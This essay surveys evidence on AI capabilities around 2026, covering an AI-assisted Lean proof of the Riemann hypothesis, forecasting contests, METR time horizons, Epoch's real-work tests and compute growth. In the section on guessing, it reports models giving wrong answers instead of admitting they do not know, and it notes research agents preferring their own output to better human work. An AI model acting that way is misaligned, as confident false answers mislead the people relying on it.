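Most of the ideas behind the new method already existed. Wang points out that Denis Serre had combined a conservation law with a Monge-Ampère equation in a simpler setting, and that others had been studying a version of the equation that uses four-part numbers called quaternions since 2003. But many specialists in waves didn't know that work. They usually passed from one scale to the next through a chain of inequalities, each of which can lose information about how waves cancel. The new method keeps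 more of that information, and Wang suggests this may be why it succeeded.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the count's upper limit.

In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but improved a known lower bound on the fraction of nontrivial zeros that lie where Riemann conjectured they all do. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and an internal version of Claude had produced in about six weeks.

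Alpöge and Claude each did a large part of the work, according to Alpöge's account, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked on a simplified version of a related problem. He wrote that Claude then made dozens of contributions that astonished him and "far outpaced me near the finish line". One contribution concerned an older argument for a different number system, in which a function is zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart, since nobody can differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another, and worked out that for a sum over the numbers up to *X* the chain should have √*X* links.

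The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which an author writes out every statement and step. A small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Until recently, people translated proofs into Lean slowly and by hand. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the leader of a project to formalize the prime number theorem, a much older result about how primes become rarer among larger numbers, recalls relying on software engineers who volunteered a few hours at weekends.

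A Lean proof can still mislead if the small program that checks it has a bug, or if the theorem in the file differs slightly from the one its author announced. Lean specialists tested for both problems within a day. They compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the statement matched the original hypothesis and that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions, and ran the argument through several independently written checkers. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

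### Whether the proofs are original

Some people objected that earlier AI proofs only recombined known techniques, and they had a point. In 2016, Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem about quantum games and left the stronger form open. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an OpenAI proof of the stronger form that starts where the 2016 paper stopped and adds tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one, and said that people had toyed with them without putting them together. But a great deal of good human mathematics also recombines known techniques. Keating's first impression of the proof of the full hypothesis, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), was that it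 was completely different.

Another possible reply is that companies try models on hundreds of open problems and publish results only for those that suit machines. That was a reasonable suspicion about the unit distance result, but it is much less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named that problem for decades as the one to watch.

The human role is a better objection, at least in this case. Alpöge's contribution to the Riemann proof came from a human brain, so the proof shows that a person and a digital model together did better than people working alone. It doesn't show that the model would have found the proof without him. The unit distance result, which Litt described as autonomous, and OpenAI's October proofs are better evidence of what a model can do without a person. Even if people have the uncomputable insight that the Lucas-Penrose argument ascribes to them,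 they didn't reach these results first.

Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician who worked without AI, has written a draft of more than 900 pages that takes a different approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, it will show that people could also solve the problem, which nobody had ruled out.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that using famous problems as benchmarks harms mathematics. They argued that solving these problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The Riemann proof illustrates their concern, since even Alpöge doesn't yet follow all of it. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was "super excited" but also found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof had come from AI, according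 to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The medallists are talking about what mathematics is for, and they don't identify anything that chips can't do. Models are also starting to help with understanding. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Wang used ChatGPT and Claude to expand the explanations in the note on local smoothing. People still may not end up understanding these proofs as well as they would have understood their own, and it will take longer than a few weeks to find out.

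### Forecasting contests

Hardly anyone expected the Riemann proof so soon. Tao had recently speculated that one might come with AI's help in 2050. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, gave a 10 percent chance that anybody would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include Riemann's, before the end of 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives both figures. A single miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless, since events given a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten.

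Forecasting contests with many questions give a better comparison, and nobody can train a model on answers that don't exist yet. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). But winning one contest is partly luck, particularly when many bots enter and only one has to do well.

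Another comparison, by Metaculus, reduces the role of luck by pitting teams against each other. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but it was 20 points a year before that.

Metaculus usually calculates a head-to-head lead as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points is like giving the actual outcome 61 percent when the bots give it 50. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 50.13 percent.

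So digital hardware is enough to match professional forecasters on questions that resolve within months, though this doesn't show that it is enough to beat them. The comparison is also weak evidence about forecasts for ten or twenty years ahead, on which nobody has had time to build up a record.

### How long a software task models can do

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can do. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. In one form, the curve is:

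*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls *h* the model's time horizon, the value of *t* at which *P* is one half. A horizon of three hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the model may need only minutes.

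All but the last of the figures below are from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last is from METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) and is based on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
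| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. It also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

These numbers are less precise than they look. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available, leaving little evidence of where its limit was. The 50 percent threshold is also low. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at that threshold, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a *b* of about 0.58. If the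 curve holds at higher success rates, the same model would have reached 95 percent only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes. That limit would matter more than the 50 percent horizon to anyone who has to rely on the work without checking it.

Tasks with a clear right answer may also overstate the models' ability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons than METR's charts. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to the 50 percent threshold, but for tasks about a ninth as long as METR's 27 hours. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two figures cover different models and different work,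 and OpenAI's researchers presumably choose which tasks to give the agents. Still, Naam is probably right that real tasks, which often depend on other tasks and on unstated wishes, are harder for models than METR's are.

### A test with real office work

The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure this gap on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Models have to gather the context themselves and use ordinary tools, and Epoch grades their work by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

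*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, including the two newest. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A model can average 82 percent and still fail every task, because a research article with one seriously wrong chart isn't fit to publish.

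The models came closest to matching people at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor. They did worse at research, where they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

Another group of researchers found similar weaknesses with a different method. They gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computation and the research questions from two of their own unpublished conference papers. The agents did everything from reviewing the literature to writing the paper. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* reports that the researchers scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Among other faults, the agents showed poor judgement about what is worth publishing and had difficulty backing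 out of dead ends. The preprint dates from July, before the strongest current models, and two papers are a very small sample.

Strangely, systems that can prove Sogge's conjecture can't write a satisfactory short article for Epoch. One likely reason is that proofs can be checked reliably. Lean either accepts a step or rejects it, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep what works, both in training and in use. No program can detect that an article has missed the point. This fits Amodei's distinction between code and work that is hard to check.

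### Guessing when they don't know

A person who doesn't know a fact can say so, and models differ widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this by asking them factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

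Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. If one answered 59 percent of the remaining 40 incorrectly and the other 4 percent, the first would give about 24 wrong answers and the second one or two.

All four models run on digital chips, so a fault that one model shows fifteen times as often as another can't come from digital computing as such. The differences must come from how the developers trained the models and set them up. Argon's results count against the view that made-up facts are a sign that chips can't support real intelligence.

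### The tasks that remain

Someone who thinks quantum or living hardware is necessary can still point to the tasks that models do badly, and that argument is logically sound. Brains do Epoch's work to Epoch's standard and no digital system yet does, so the record can't rule out that some of this work needs something chips lack.

But nothing in the failures suggests that the chips are the cause. Judging what matters in a set of results isn't obviously a quantum computation, and nobody has shown that neurons in a dish can do it. In February 2026 the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tested models on his own tasks, and they failed all of them. But scores have been rising on the same kind of hardware. OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 percent in October. Progress may stall before models reach the level of a good employee, but the chips wouldn't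 necessarily be the reason.

There is the least evidence on how these models compare with people at physical work and at dealing with other people. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence that a digital system can repair a boiler or calm a frightened patient. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but under a definition that covers only intellectual work on a computer. By the article's own account, that definition excludes most actual jobs, and it also excludes much of what Chong and Seth meant by AGI.

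### Growth in computation over the same years

Developers used far more computation for training over the same period. DeepMind's Gopher took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in 2021, by the usual estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* gives fivefold yearly growth for the most computation-intensive models. At that rate, the largest training runs would reach about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP five years after Gopher, and the increase from late 2022 to late 2026 would be 625-fold. METR's time horizon rose about 3,200-fold over those four years, from 30 seconds to 27 hours, though on different sets of tasks.

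Algorithms, data and tools improved steadily along with computation, so many explanations of the ability fit the record equally well. Suppose that each year computation grows fivefold, the efficiency of algorithms threefold, and the time horizon tenfold. The horizon could be proportional to computation raised to the power 1.43, with no contribution from algorithms (5^1.43 ≈ 10), or to efficiency raised to the power 2.1, with no contribution from computation (3^2.1 ≈ 10). Every mixture in between fits too, and ten more years of the same trends wouldn't show which explanation is right.

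A fall in prediction error, or loss, doesn't separate the effect of more computation from the effects of better algorithms and better data, because all three lower it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of several models on computer code that the company had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki also notes that reasoning at length makes a model more capable without lowering its loss.

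To tell the causes apart, researchers need cases in which only one changes, as in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on small models. Anthropic may have provided another. METR spent August to October 2026 examining the company's internal data and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computation hadn't caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but stressed how uncertain that number is.

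Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index behind the estimate also measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Even if METR is right, computation was still growing throughout, so the finding concerns only what made progress faster. AI research assistants also run on chips, using computation that could otherwise have gone into larger training runs, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of scale from those of better methods.
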